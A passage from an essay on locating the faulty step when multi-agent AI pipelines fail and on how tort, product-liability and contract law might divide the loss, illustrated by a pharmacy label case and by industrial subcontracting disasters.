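In and colleagues argue that benchmarks with a single right answer, including Who&When, understate what AI models can do. A model that names a reasonable step as the cause of a failure gets no credit if the annotators settled on another one. Their own benchmark, MP-Bench, ranks steps by how many experts marked them. They tested each model several times, ranked the steps by how often it named them, and compared the two rankings on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on long runs and 0.79 on short ones, against 0.13 and 0.31 for random guesses. Combining models from different developers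 improved the results slightly.

The criticism of single-answer scoring is convincing, but a high score on MP-Bench means that a model agrees with experts, who could all be wrong about the cause. How much experts disagree also depends on what researchers ask them. The MP-Bench experts could mark as many steps as they liked, so some may just have been quicker to call something a mistake. The experts who labelled TraceElephant had to choose one decisive step. Before they discussed their answers, their agreement scored 0.64 for the step and 0.72 for the agent, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a lawsuit, two honest expert witnesses could still read the same complete trace and blame different firms.

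### The best results of autumn 2026

In 2025, models' accuracy at identifying the exact step on Who&When was close to chance. Newer models do much better on Who&When. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models the transcript and asked where the mistake was. Other researchers have tried to organise the evidence first. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) works backwards from the final result, keeping the steps connected by a handoff or by a distinctive number or phrase. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) examines individual handoffs to determine whether the receiving agent introduced an error, passed one on or repaired one.

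| Failed runs | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short runs | GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly | 65.1% | 52.4% |
| Who&When, long runs | Claude Opus 4.8, asked directly | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Who&When, all runs | Claude Sonnet 5.5 with CoLFA | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| LongRCA, runs of 156 steps on average | GLM-5.3-Flash with CoLFA | 52.3% | 23.6% |
| Who&When, long runs with natural errors | BLADE | 58.6% | 31.0% |
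| Who&When Pro, runs with planted errors | BLADE | 84.0% | 80.9% |

The rows are not directly comparable. Luo and colleagues gave the model the correct task answers for Who&When but not for LongRCA, and Guo and colleagues never gave them. Zheng and colleagues' percentages for long runs are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests a test set of 28 runs, so each run would change the score by 3.6 percentage points.

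The two BLADE results are the most useful for judging what would happen after a real accident. In runs from the same agent framework, Magentic-One, BLADE found 80.9% of the errors that researchers had planted but only 31.0% of those that arose naturally. A planted error may stand out from the steps around it, while a natural one can develop gradually. Errors in long chains are also still difficult to locate. In the LongRCA runs, only 36% of answers came within five steps of the right one.

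How an investigator organises the evidence can matter as much as which model it uses. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) traced how errors spread through each run. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, they found the step that caused the failure in 50.0% of short runs and 32.8% of long ones. On TraceElephant, *RecordRoute* (2026) reports 27.1% for a method trained on labelled failures, below the 30.3% that Chen and colleagues reached when their investigator was given the correct answers.

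Zheng and colleagues also found that models can contain information about a failure that their answers leave out. They trained a simple classifier to find the faulty step from the internal activity of a small model, Qwen 7B. The classifier was right in 47.6% of short runs, while the model's own answers were right in about 13%. This supports the view that low scores partly reflect how researchers test models, but the technique requires access to the model's internals and a set of failures with known causes.

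### Testing a cause by running the job again

All of these methods rely on reading a finished transcript. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading alone cannot distinguish a cause of the failure from an event that merely preceded it. They propose an experiment instead, in which an investigator restores the system to a point before the failure, changes only the suspected cause and lets the agent continue.

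*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses such experiments to score AI investigators. The investigator picks one step in a failed run and proposes a different action. The original agent then continues from that point five times. The score is the agent's success rate minus its rate when it repeats its original action, because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second try without help. On 62 failures in a simulated online shop, the best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points. There were five failures that none of the models could repair.

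This approach needs no expert to decide on the right answer, and it is harder to exploit with shortcuts. One shortcut is to always blame the last step. Canale and Soulis cite a finding by Naagarajan and Streif that this is right 67% to 96% of the time on some benchmarks, though *RecordRoute* reports a rate of about 2% on TraceElephant. However, Canale and Soulis acknowledge that a repair can work at a step other than the one where the trouble began.

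Restoring the earlier state is also difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test system in which tools failed at random, then restored each state several times. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tool calls failed. Once they saved that too, every copy matched the original. An investigator who checked only that reruns agreed with one another could therefore get the same wrong result every time.

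Pakhomov and Nijkamp add that exact replay may be impossible with models that a developer runs on its own servers. Only vendor A can restart vendor A's agent, so the pharmacy would also have to rely on a potential defendant to run the experiment.

### The faulty step and the party at fault

At least four steps contributed to the wrong label. The pharmacy's agent sent a request with no field for frequency, vendor A omitted "weekly", vendor B guessed "daily", and the pharmacist approved the result. Each definition of cause gives a different answer.

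| Definition of the cause | Result in the pharmacy case |
|---|---|
| Earliest step whose correction would have prevented the failure (Who&When) | The pharmacy's request, if an extra field would have kept "weekly"; otherwise vendor A's omission |
| Point at which the failure became inevitable, allowing for later checks (TraceElephant) | The pharmacist's approval, if checking the dose was the pharmacist's job |
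| How each agent used what it received (BLADE) | Vendor A lost information, vendor B added an unsupported word, and the pharmacist passed the error on |
| Any step where a different action would have saved the job (ReplayRCA) | Possibly all four |

Liao and colleagues note that several steps in a run can meet the Who&When definition, and that the benchmark uses the earliest by convention. This convention is useful to researchers who need one answer to score against, but it is a poor reason to make a firm pay.

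TraceElephant's definition is closer to legal thinking because it includes who was responsible for catching a mistake. Under it, if an agent invents a fact and a later agent is responsible for checking it, the fault lies with the missed check. But this would let vendor A escape blame because someone else was supposed to catch its error. A court can find both that vendor A broke its contract and that the pharmacist was careless.

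Such findings depend on facts that a trace seldom contains. Whether vendor B was wrong to guess depends partly on what it had promised to do with incomplete directions. Whether the pharmacist was careless depends on whether the pharmacist could read the language and had enough time. An investigator would look for the answers in contracts, staff instructions and work schedules, and in what other pharmacies do.

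One firm's agent may also make a mistake that another firm caused. Vendor B's agent might have written "daily" because vendor B's prompt told it never to leave a direction incomplete. Or the developer's model might tend to fill such gaps whatever the prompt says. Both explanations would produce the same label and the same output log. To tell them apart, someone would need to know the prompt and the model version, and rerun the job with a different prompt.

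## How the law assigns a loss along a chain

The patient can claim compensation without reconstructing the whole trace. Civil courts usually decide whether a claim is more likely true than not, and different kinds of claim require different facts. The patient could argue that a firm was careless, that it must answer for someone else's carelessness, that its product was defective, or that it broke a contract. The rules vary by country, but the pharmacy is usually the easiest firm to claim against. It is harder to predict how much of the loss the pharmacy can then pass on to its suppliers.

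### Negligence

A patient who sues for negligence has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused an injury that the law compensates. The pharmacy clearly owes its patients this duty, so the dispute would be about what reasonable care required. The American law firm FKKS expects courts to examine how a company chose its AI vendor, tested the agent, monitored its outputs and responded to incidents. A pharmacy that tried the system on old prescriptions, and had someone who reads each language check the results, would be in a better position than one that relied on the vendor's sales material. The standard of care is likely to rise as good practice becomes established.

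The claim against the vendors is less certain. Vendor A never dealt with the patient, but it sold a prescription-reading service to a pharmacy, so it could easily foresee that a misread dose might injure someone. The developer sold a general-purpose model, so it can more plausibly argue that it owed this patient no duty.

Causation is less of an obstacle than one might expect with so many firms. The usual test is whether the injury would have happened without the defendant's mistake. If vendor A had passed on "weekly", vendor B would presumably have translated it, so vendor A's omission passes the test, as does vendor B's guess. An injury can have several legal causes, and vendor A does not escape liability merely because vendor B was also careless. Carelessness is harder to prove, because a patient who has only the label may not know that vendor A exists, let alone how it tested its software.

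Gabison and Xian describe two ways American courts might help the patient. If a system is very complex or opaque, a court may infer carelessness from the harm itself, which comes close to making the firm liable however careful it was. If a court cannot separate the causes, it may impose joint and several liability, which lets the patient claim the whole loss from any one of the firms responsible.

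Suppose the loss is $1 million and a court assigns 40% of the fault to the pharmacy, 35% to vendor A and 25% to vendor B. Vendor A has only $50,000. If each firm owed only its own share, the patient would collect $400,000 from the pharmacy, $50,000 from vendor A and $250,000 from vendor B, or $700,000 in all. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full $1 million from the pharmacy, which then bears the risk that vendor A cannot pay its share. Many American states have restricted this rule, so the result may depend on where the patient sues.

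Firms have had little success arguing that their software was itself responsible. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and held the airline responsible for the information on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. The tribunal handles small claims and awarded only about 800 Canadian dollars, so the case is more useful as an illustration than as a precedent.

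A California statute, AB 316, rules out a similar argument. Since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Neither the pharmacy nor its vendors could use that defence there, but each could still argue that it took reasonable care or that another firm's mistake caused the injury.

### Answering for someone else's mistake

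Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for harm an employee wrongfully causes at work, even if the employer took every care. This may be the simplest way for the patient to get compensation. If the pharmacist carelessly approved the label, the pharmacy is liable as the pharmacist's employer, and the patient does not have to prove anything about the vendors. But the pharmacist may have done as well as anyone could when checking a large batch of labels in unfamiliar languages. The patient would then have to argue that the pharmacy itself was negligent for relying on a check that could not work.

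A client is generally not liable for the wrongs of an independent contractor. To tell a contractor from an employee, courts look at the contract and at how much control the client has over the work, an issue that has come up repeatedly with gig platforms. Vendor A chooses its own methods and serves other customers, so it looks like a contractor. The pharmacy is liable if its own employee carelessly misreads a prescription, but may not be if vendor A does. This gives firms a reason to contract work out rather than have employees do it. The sales tax in Coase's example had the opposite effect, because it favoured work done in-house.

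The rule has important exceptions. A client can be liable for carelessly selecting or supervising a contractor, which requires proof of what the client knew or should have checked. A client can also have a "non-delegable duty". The name is misleading, because the client may delegate the work but remains liable if the contractor is careless.

In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a pupil had suffered a severe brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by a contractor. The UK Supreme Court held that the school authority could owe the pupil a non-delegable duty, because the pupil was vulnerable, was in the school's care, and had no control over whether the school used contractors. The school had also handed over part of a job it had taken on. A pharmacy's patient is in a similar position in some respects, but it is uncertain how far courts would extend the reasoning. Even if they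 applied it to pharmacies, the patient would still have to prove that the vendor was careless.

An AI agent is not a legal person, so courts have to decide which company answers for what it does. FKKS expects them to borrow from the law on human agents. Under that law, a company can be answerable for an act if it authorised the act, here through its instructions or software settings, led others to believe that the agent had authority, or knowingly accepted the benefits afterwards. These tests suit orders and promises. Courts could use them to decide whether the pharmacy must pay for a translation its agent ordered from vendor B, but not whether vendor B translated it carefully.

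A vendor can also be liable as its customer's agent. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants brought discrimination claims against a company whose software screens applications for employers. A federal court in California let the claims proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, but did not decide whether Workday had discriminated. The claims rest on statutes that define an employer to include its agents, so the theory does not directly apply to a patient's injury. Still, the ruling shows that a customer who hires a vendor may not be the only defendant.

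### Product liability in the United States

Under product liability, the patient has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but usually not that anyone was careless. Gabison and Xian explain that in the United States an injured person can claim against any firm in the supply chain. The defect may be in the design, the manufacture or the warnings.

The first obstacle is whether vendor A sold a product, which American courts treat as a question of fact for each piece of software. If the court decides that vendor A provided a service, the patient usually has to prove negligence. Even for a product, strict liability can differ little from negligence when the defect is in the design, because courts often compare the design with safer alternatives available to the firm. An inexpensive alternative here would be a request form with a field for frequency.

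### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, removes the first obstacle by defining software as a product. It covers products that firms first put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, a date that a correction published in May 2026 made one day earlier. Products already on the market by then remain under the 1985 rules.

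Each of the 27 member states has to write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026, and most have been slow. In late summer, the law firm Reed Smith counted three that had finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania (*EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). Germany published its act on 27 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), so at least four have finished. Eleven other states had drafts when Reed Smith counted, so the total may be higher. But Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline. Patients in a late state may have to wait, because people generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until national law contains it.

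Under the directive, the patient can claim against the product's manufacturer and the manufacturer of any defective component that the main manufacturer built in or allowed others to build in. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can also claim against its importer or authorised representative. A distributor is liable only if the patient cannot identify any of these firms in the EU and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. The same rule applies to online platforms under certain conditions. The one-month limit could help a patient trace a chain of suppliers one firm at a time.

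| Party in the pharmacy case | Possible position under the directive | Argument it might make |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | Manufacturer, if it developed the label system for its own use | It only used a system that others had built |
| Vendors A and B | Manufacturers of their own agents, or of components in the pharmacy's system | The defect came from the pharmacy's design or instructions |
| Developer of the shared model | Manufacturer of a component | The vendor's prompt caused the error, and the model was not defective |
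| EU importer of a foreign vendor's agent | Liable alongside the vendor | The agent was not defective |

Whether the pharmacy counts as a manufacturer depends on how much of the system it built. Januschewsky thinks a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT does not become a manufacturer. But the European Union's definition includes a firm that develops a product for its own use. This could include a pharmacy that assembled an agent, wrote its instructions and connected it to vendors. Vendor A might then have a defence as a component manufacturer, because the pharmacy's request had no field for frequency.

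The patient still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the directive makes this easier. Once the patient has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would matter for a trace of several thousand lines.

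A court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Once the patient has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused any damage typical of such a defect. If the patient faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect or the causal link, for example because the system is technically complex, it is enough to prove that the defect, the link or both are likely. The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions.

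The duty to disclose covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". If vendor A routinely deletes its logs after 30 days, it may have nothing to disclose, and it is unclear whether a court would then presume a defect. The patient might instead be helped by the presumption that applies when proof is excessively difficult. The directive therefore weakens the incentive to keep poor records but may not remove it.

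Firms that are liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable. None of them can reduce what it owes the patient by pointing to a third party's mistake or relying on a contract that excludes its liability. A patient has three years to sue, starting when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the identity of the liable firm, which helps when it takes months to identify a vendor. In most cases the right to compensation ends after ten years, or after 25 if the injury was slow to appear.

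A firm that has paid can seek recourse against the others under national law. An exception protects software suppliers with fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets. If the manufacturer of the main product has agreed not to claim against such a supplier, it cannot later recover the loss from that supplier. A small supplier could therefore cause an injury and pay nothing, as long as the patient claims against the larger firm.

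The directive covers only people, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and lost or corrupted data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. The patient could claim wages lost because of the injury, but a customer whose agent buys the wrong shares could not claim the lost money, and the pharmacy could not claim the cost of recalling its labels.

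It is also unclear how courts will treat a product whose only fault is producing wrong text. In 2021, the EU's highest court considered the case of a reader who was injured after following an Austrian newspaper's advice to apply grated horseradish to the skin for two to five hours. The newspaper should have said minutes. The court held that the advice did not make the printed newspaper a defective product under the old directive. The patient would therefore do better to argue that vendor B's software was defective than that its translation was. A vendor might reply that this distinction makes little sense for software that only produces text.

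### The AI Act and the withdrawn liability directive

The EU's AI Act mainly regulates conduct before any harm occurs. It gives deployers different duties from providers, which develop an AI system and put it on the market or into service under their own name. Most of these duties apply to systems that the act classes as high-risk. A deployer becomes a provider under Article 25 if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk (Hennis, 2026, *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*).

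Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with the suppliers of its components and tools on the information and technical help they will give. This would address some of the problems with records that cross company boundaries, but the provider may not know who its suppliers are if an agent chooses them during the job. The requirement would apply to the pharmacy's chain only if the label system were high-risk, for example because the law treated it as a medical device that needs outside approval.

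The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has since postponed a core part of the act in a package of amendments known as the omnibus (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The European Commission originally proposed delaying the duties until December 2027 at the latest for most high-risk uses, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay could also affect compensation. Under the Product Liability Directive, breaking a mandatory safety rule can lead a court to presume that a product is defective, but that presumption cannot rest on a rule that does not yet apply.

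The AI Act itself gives an injured person no right to damages. In 2022, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove through disclosure rules and a presumption of causation. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a Socialist member who also supports new rules, about responsibility along the AI value chain.

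Kokalari's argument does not resolve the question of compensation, because duties and fines do not pay for an injury. But the case for a new directive is narrower than in 2022, since the Product Liability Directive now covers many physical injuries. The withdrawn rules would have helped most in claims against a deployer that is not a manufacturer, such as a pharmacy that only used a finished system, and in claims for losses that product liability excludes.

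### Contract

The patient may have a contract with the pharmacy and could claim that the pharmacy broke an express or implied promise. In some places the law treats dispensing as a sale, with implied promises about the goods. In others it treats dispensing as a professional service, in which the pharmacy promises only reasonable care. The patient usually has no contract with either vendor, so could not enforce a promise of 99% accuracy that vendor A made to the pharmacy.

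The loss therefore has to move back along the chain one contract at a time. The patient claims from the pharmacy, the pharmacy from vendor A, and vendor A perhaps from the developer. A missing contract, an insolvent firm or a strict limit on damages can stop the loss from moving further at any point.

Contracts matter most when nobody is physically hurt, because product liability is usually unavailable and negligence law often restricts claims for purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves the client to bear losses from its AI agent. Under the new directive, a company that sells an agent under its own brand would be liable without fault for injuries, but not for money the agent loses.

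### How suppliers limit what they pay

Companies use contract clauses to move a loss. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from a particular cause. A disclaimer excludes a type of liability or loss, and a cap sets the most that a party will pay. FKKS expects businesses to seek indemnities from AI vendors for malfunctions and unauthorised actions, while vendors try to disclaim liability and limit damages. Vendors may also make human review a condition of the contract. If vendor B's terms required a reader of the target language to check each label, the pharmacy might have broken the contract itself and lost its claim.

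Software contracts often set the cap at one year's fees. Suppose the pharmacy pays vendor A $12,000 a year and vendor B $18,000, and has paid the patient the full $1 million. The table shows how much the pharmacy could recover if the shares of fault are the same as before.

| Terms between the firms | Vendor A pays | Vendor B pays | Pharmacy bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| No caps, and both vendors can pay | $350,000 | $250,000 | $400,000 |
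| Caps equal to one year's fees | $12,000 | $18,000 | $970,000 |
| No caps, but vendor A has only $50,000 | $50,000 | $250,000 | $700,000 |
| Caps of $300,000, backed by insurance | $300,000 | $250,000 | $450,000 |

The patient receives $1 million in every row, but the vendors' incentives to take care differ greatly. A rich vendor with a low cap has much the same incentives as a judgment-proof one. At the 1% yearly risk used earlier, the cap reduces vendor A's expected payment to $120 a year if only the pharmacy claims, so vendor A would again refuse to spend $2,000 on a check that prevented the accident. The pharmacy could pay for the check through a higher fee, but it would have to know that the check was worth buying and confirm that vendor A ran it.

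A cap in the pharmacy's contract does not bind the patient, who could sue vendor A directly for the full loss. Courts may also scrutinize a disclaimer by a firm that designed or controlled the agent. But the patient would still have to find the vendor and prove a claim against it, and could collect only as much as vendor A's assets allow.

An uncapped indemnity from vendor A is worth at most $50,000 unless insurance backs it. Ordinary business insurance may not cover the accident. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced generative AI exclusions that insurers can choose to add, and the broadest of these applies to bodily injury. Technology errors-and-omissions policies, which cover customers' losses from faulty work, often exclude bodily injury too. A vendor with both kinds of policy could therefore still have no cover for the patient's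 claim.

Reed Smith advises companies to check their insurance policies for exclusions and geographical limits, and to check whether the cover fits the indemnities they have given. A pharmacy that wants protection would also have to ask its vendors for their full policies, because a certificate showing $1 million of liability insurance may not mention an exclusion for AI.

### Whether long chains leave a gap in the law

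Some regulators and lawyers think existing law determines who is liable when agents do harm. Hennis reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, described agents as tools at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026 and resisted the idea that they "break loose". Ferguson added that when companies had reported systems acting beyond human control, audit trails later showed that the systems had followed someone's instructions. His remarks have no legal force. Hennis concludes that liability follows control, so a deployer answers for the tasks and access it gave an agent, and a developer for the agent's design.

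This view fits the pharmacy well in one respect, since the pharmacy chose to use an agent that could send work to outside vendors. It helps less with dividing the loss, because the pharmacy instructed one vendor to extract a direction and another to translate it, and nobody gave an instruction to write "daily".

In a post on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, Srinivasan argues that current rules assume a single agent with a known developer and fail when agents from several companies combine during a job. For example, the American doctrine on component parts assumes that a manufacturer selected its components in advance. If an orchestrator picks a supplier by itself, it is unclear whether the orchestrator's developer has assembled a product.

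The EU directive is similarly unclear. The main manufacturer is liable for a component only if it built the component in, or authorised or consented to someone else doing so. A court would have to decide whether permission to hire any suitable supplier counts as consent to each supplier the agent hires. If it does not, the patient could still claim against the supplier as the manufacturer of its own agent, but that supplier may be small, foreign or hard to find.

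Srinivasan also argues that an employer's liability depends on having authorised the agent's specific actions, so it fails when agents delegate across company boundaries. This argument seems overstated. Employers are often liable for acts they never approved, or even prohibited, if the acts were closely enough connected with the job. A company that lets its agent choose suppliers has arguably authorised the choice. The ordinary rule about independent contractors is a bigger obstacle to liability, because it would protect the pharmacy even if a manager had personally chosen vendor A.

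Her strongest argument is that without a record of what passed between the agents, a court has little basis for dividing the fault. AB 316 does not determine which of several companies should pay. Joint and several liability solves part of this problem, because the patient does not have to prove each firm's share. But the patient still has to prove that a particular firm is liable at all, and the firms need the missing records to settle their shares among themselves.

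Gabison and Xian warn that holding only the orchestrator liable gives the makers of the other agents no incentive to improve them. Recourse could restore that incentive, but a cap of one year's fees largely removes it. Gabison and Xian also note that legal economists favour placing liability on whoever can avoid the accident at the lowest cost. In the pharmacy case that may well be vendor A, which could have rejected a prescription reading that had no frequency. The law could then compensate the patient in full and still leave most of the loss with a firm that was less able to prevent the injury.

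Kolt doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work as well for AI agents as they do for people, because agents can make decisions that nobody can interpret, at great speed and scale. He argues for new technical and legal infrastructure to support liability. If he is right, liability may fail to prevent harm even where it compensates victims.

When a patient is physically injured and a solvent business used the agent, existing law will probably give the patient someone to claim from, though less reliably if the business only used a finished product and took reasonable care. Existing law offers less protection when the person harmed is also the deployer. Suppose someone asks a personal agent to file a tax return, and it hires two other agents, one of which enters the wrong income. The resulting penalty is a financial loss, so the EU directive does not cover it, and the suppliers'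 terms may disclaim liability for it. The user gave the instruction and may be the only person in the chain whom the tax authority can identify.

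## What subcontracting in factories and construction shows

Courts have had little chance to apply these rules to chains of AI agents. But clothing brands, builders and oil companies have divided dangerous work among many firms for decades, and judges, public inquiries and researchers have studied what went wrong. In several cases, the firm at the top controlled the price and the schedule but did not know, or did not ask, how safely its suppliers worked. Some attempts to fix this have produced measurable results.

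### How firms shed employment but keep control

The economist David Weil described the "fissured workplace" in a 2014 book. A hotel's cleaners and receptionists, for example, may wear its uniform but work for separate contractors. In Weil's account, a lead firm concentrates on what earns it the most, such as its brand, and moves other work to contractors or franchisees. It then uses detailed standards and close monitoring to make them deliver what it wants. In Equitable Growth's *In conversation with David Weil*, he says franchising lets a company "shed and yet control".

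The lead firm saves money partly because many legal duties, such as paying overtime and insuring workers against injury, fall on the contractor as the employer. It can also save on wages. Employees of one company compare their pay, so a hotel that pays its managers well may feel pressure to pay its cleaners more than the going rate. If it hires a cleaning company instead, it only has to negotiate a price. Contractors compete on that price, and much of the pressure to lower it falls on their workers.

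Weil argues that information technology helped fissuring spread by making it cheaper to monitor outside firms. AI agents could make monitoring cheaper still, but a firm monitors what it cares about. The pharmacy can measure how quickly vendor A returns each prescription and what it charges, without knowing whether vendor A checks for missing words.

### Subcontracting and injuries

In 2001, Quinlan, Mayhew and Bohle reviewed 93 studies of insecure work in industrialised countries. In 76 of them, insecure work was associated with worse health and safety, such as more injuries or less knowledge of the safety rules. More than 25 of the studies concerned outsourcing, and well over 90% of those found that outsourcing was associated with worse health and safety. *Under pressure, out of control, or home alone* (Quinlan and Bohle, 2008) returned to the research on outsourcing and home-based work.

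Their explanation combines economic pressure, disorganisation and regulatory failure. A contractor with a low fixed price may hurry or save on training. On a site with workers from six companies, nobody may know who is responsible for a loose scaffold. Inspectors also struggle to keep track of small firms that come and go, and safety laws written for a single employer may not make clear which firm has to act. A review of construction research for SafeWork NSW, the workplace safety regulator in New South Wales, discusses similar factors and counts the transfer of safety responsibilities as one of the economic pressures.

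The number of studies that found harm does not measure how large the harm is. Companies may outsource their most dangerous jobs first, in which case contractors would have more injuries even if they were just as careful. Hiring judgment-proof suppliers for risky work would produce the same pattern. But small contractors may report a smaller share of their injuries, which would hide some of the harm. The association between subcontracting and harm is well established, but how much of that harm subcontracting causes is less certain.

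### Rana Plaza

On 24 April 2013, an eight-storey building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed. It killed more than 1,130 people, according to Human Rights Watch's *Robust Guidelines for EU Companies Vital to Accountability Law* (2026). Most of the dead worked in the building's five clothing factories, which supplied foreign brands. The owner had added floors illegally, and the factories' machines and generators put more strain on the structure than the shops and offices it was designed for.

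The day before the collapse, cracks appeared and an engineer warned that the building was unsafe. A bank and the shops on the lower floors closed, but factory managers ordered their workers back. Auditors had visited at least two of the factories under a labour code that European retailers used. The code did not cover structural engineering, so a factory could do well in the audit even if its building was at risk of collapse.

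The brands also had poor records of where their clothes came from. Benetton first denied any link to the building, then confirmed that a factory there had filled an order for it. Campaigners searched the rubble for labels to identify the other customers.

The owner, the factory managers and the local authorities could all have kept people out of the building. The brands had influence through their orders, but could not use it in a building they did not know about. The workers knew about the cracks, but many feared losing their wages if they stayed home.

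Compensation came mainly from a $30 million fund that the International Labour Organization oversaw. The fund relied on voluntary donations and took until June 2015 to reach its target. An Ontario court dismissed a claim against the retailer Loblaw, whose supplier had subcontracted work to a factory in the building. The court applied Bangladeshi law and found that Loblaw owed no duty of care to the factory's employees.

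### Grenfell Tower

The June 2017 fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people. Flames spread up the building through combustible cladding that contractors had fitted during a recent refurbishment. The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found that the firms that chose the materials each thought someone else was responsible for making sure the materials were safe. The cladding subcontractor, Harley, assumed that others on the project, and ultimately the council's building inspectors, would catch any problem.

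The fire engineer, Exova, wrote in a draft report that the refurbishment would not make fire more likely to spread up the outside, and promised to confirm this in a later version. It never did, and nobody insisted on it. According to the trade magazine Building, the inquiry called Exova's work "incomplete and inaccurate" in important respects, but accepted that Exova had been badly briefed. The pharmacy's request to vendor A was similarly flawed because it did not ask for the frequency.

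Several checkers can be worse than one if each relies on the others. If a reviewer who expects no one else to look has a 50% chance of noticing a dangerous material, five reviewers working that hard independently would have a 97% chance of catching it between them. But if each relies on the others and has only a 5% chance of noticing, their combined chance is about 23%, less than half that of the single reviewer.

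Important records existed, but the people who needed them did not have them. Arconic, which made the cladding panels, had test results showing how badly they burned in the form used on Grenfell Tower, and the inquiry found that it had deliberately concealed the danger. Assembling the full account took seven years and a public inquiry with legal powers to compel evidence. In 2023, before the inquiry had apportioned blame, companies and public bodies settled civil claims by about 900 people for a reported £150 million.

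### Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010, oil and gas burst out of a well in the Gulf of Mexico while a crew was preparing to leave it temporarily sealed. Explosions on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 men, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. BP held the lease, Transocean employed the rig's crew, and Halliburton supplied the cement and helped monitor the well.

BP had excellent records, since its Houston office received data from the well in real time. But BP and the crew misread a test of whether the well was sealed, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2014). To save money, BP had used leftover material that caused a false reading, and it had told the crew to take the reading from a different pipe than usual. A BP engineer onshore shared a crucial observation about the pressure with BP's supervisor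 on the rig, but Transocean's crew did not have it. Once BP had accepted the test, people on the rig probably believed that the well was secure, which made them slower to recognise the blowout.

Transocean also had chances to prevent or limit the disaster. Its crew missed an early warning in the pressure data, and the company had not properly maintained the blowout preventer, the equipment meant to seal the well in an emergency.

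The judge held BP 67% responsible for the blowout, Transocean 30% and Halliburton 3%, as AFP (2014) reported. BP's share was larger partly because it had set up the dangerous situation and had time to consider its choices, while Transocean's crew had to react within minutes. Halliburton's cement was unstable, and the company had destroyed computer simulations after the accident. The judge called this conduct egregious, but he based Halliburton's 3% on poor monitoring and assigned no fault for the cement, because he found that it had not caused the blowout.

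These percentages did not determine what each firm finally paid. The court upheld BP's indemnities to its contractors. Halliburton said this meant BP had to cover compensatory damages claims against Halliburton, according to a statement quoted in Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal judge finds BP E&P negligent in Macondo crude oil spill*. Halliburton had separately settled with a group of claimants. All three firms could afford large payments, and BP has put its own total cost at more than $60 billion. The victims of Rana Plaza had to rely on donations, even though the immediate causes of that collapse were much simpler to explain.

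### Binding the buyers

Within weeks of the Rana Plaza collapse, clothing brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 brands eventually joined. It was a contract that the unions could enforce through arbitration, unlike earlier codes of conduct. Independent engineers inspected the factories and published their findings. Brands had to disclose the factories they used, including subcontractors. They also had to help factories afford repairs and stop buying from any that refused to make them. Workers gained the right to refuse unsafe work without losing pay.

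The Accord covered about 1,600 factories and two million workers. When its first five-year term ended in 2018, factories had fixed roughly 85% of the hazards found in the initial inspections. Unions took two brands to arbitration for failing to get their suppliers to make repairs on time, and one settled for $2.3 million.

These results have no comparison group, and other inspection programmes were running in Bangladesh at the same time, so the Accord may not have caused every repair. The results also count hazards rather than injuries. But fire doors and stronger columns are more direct evidence of safety than a certificate, and few factories could have paid for them if the brands had done nothing but demand lower prices.

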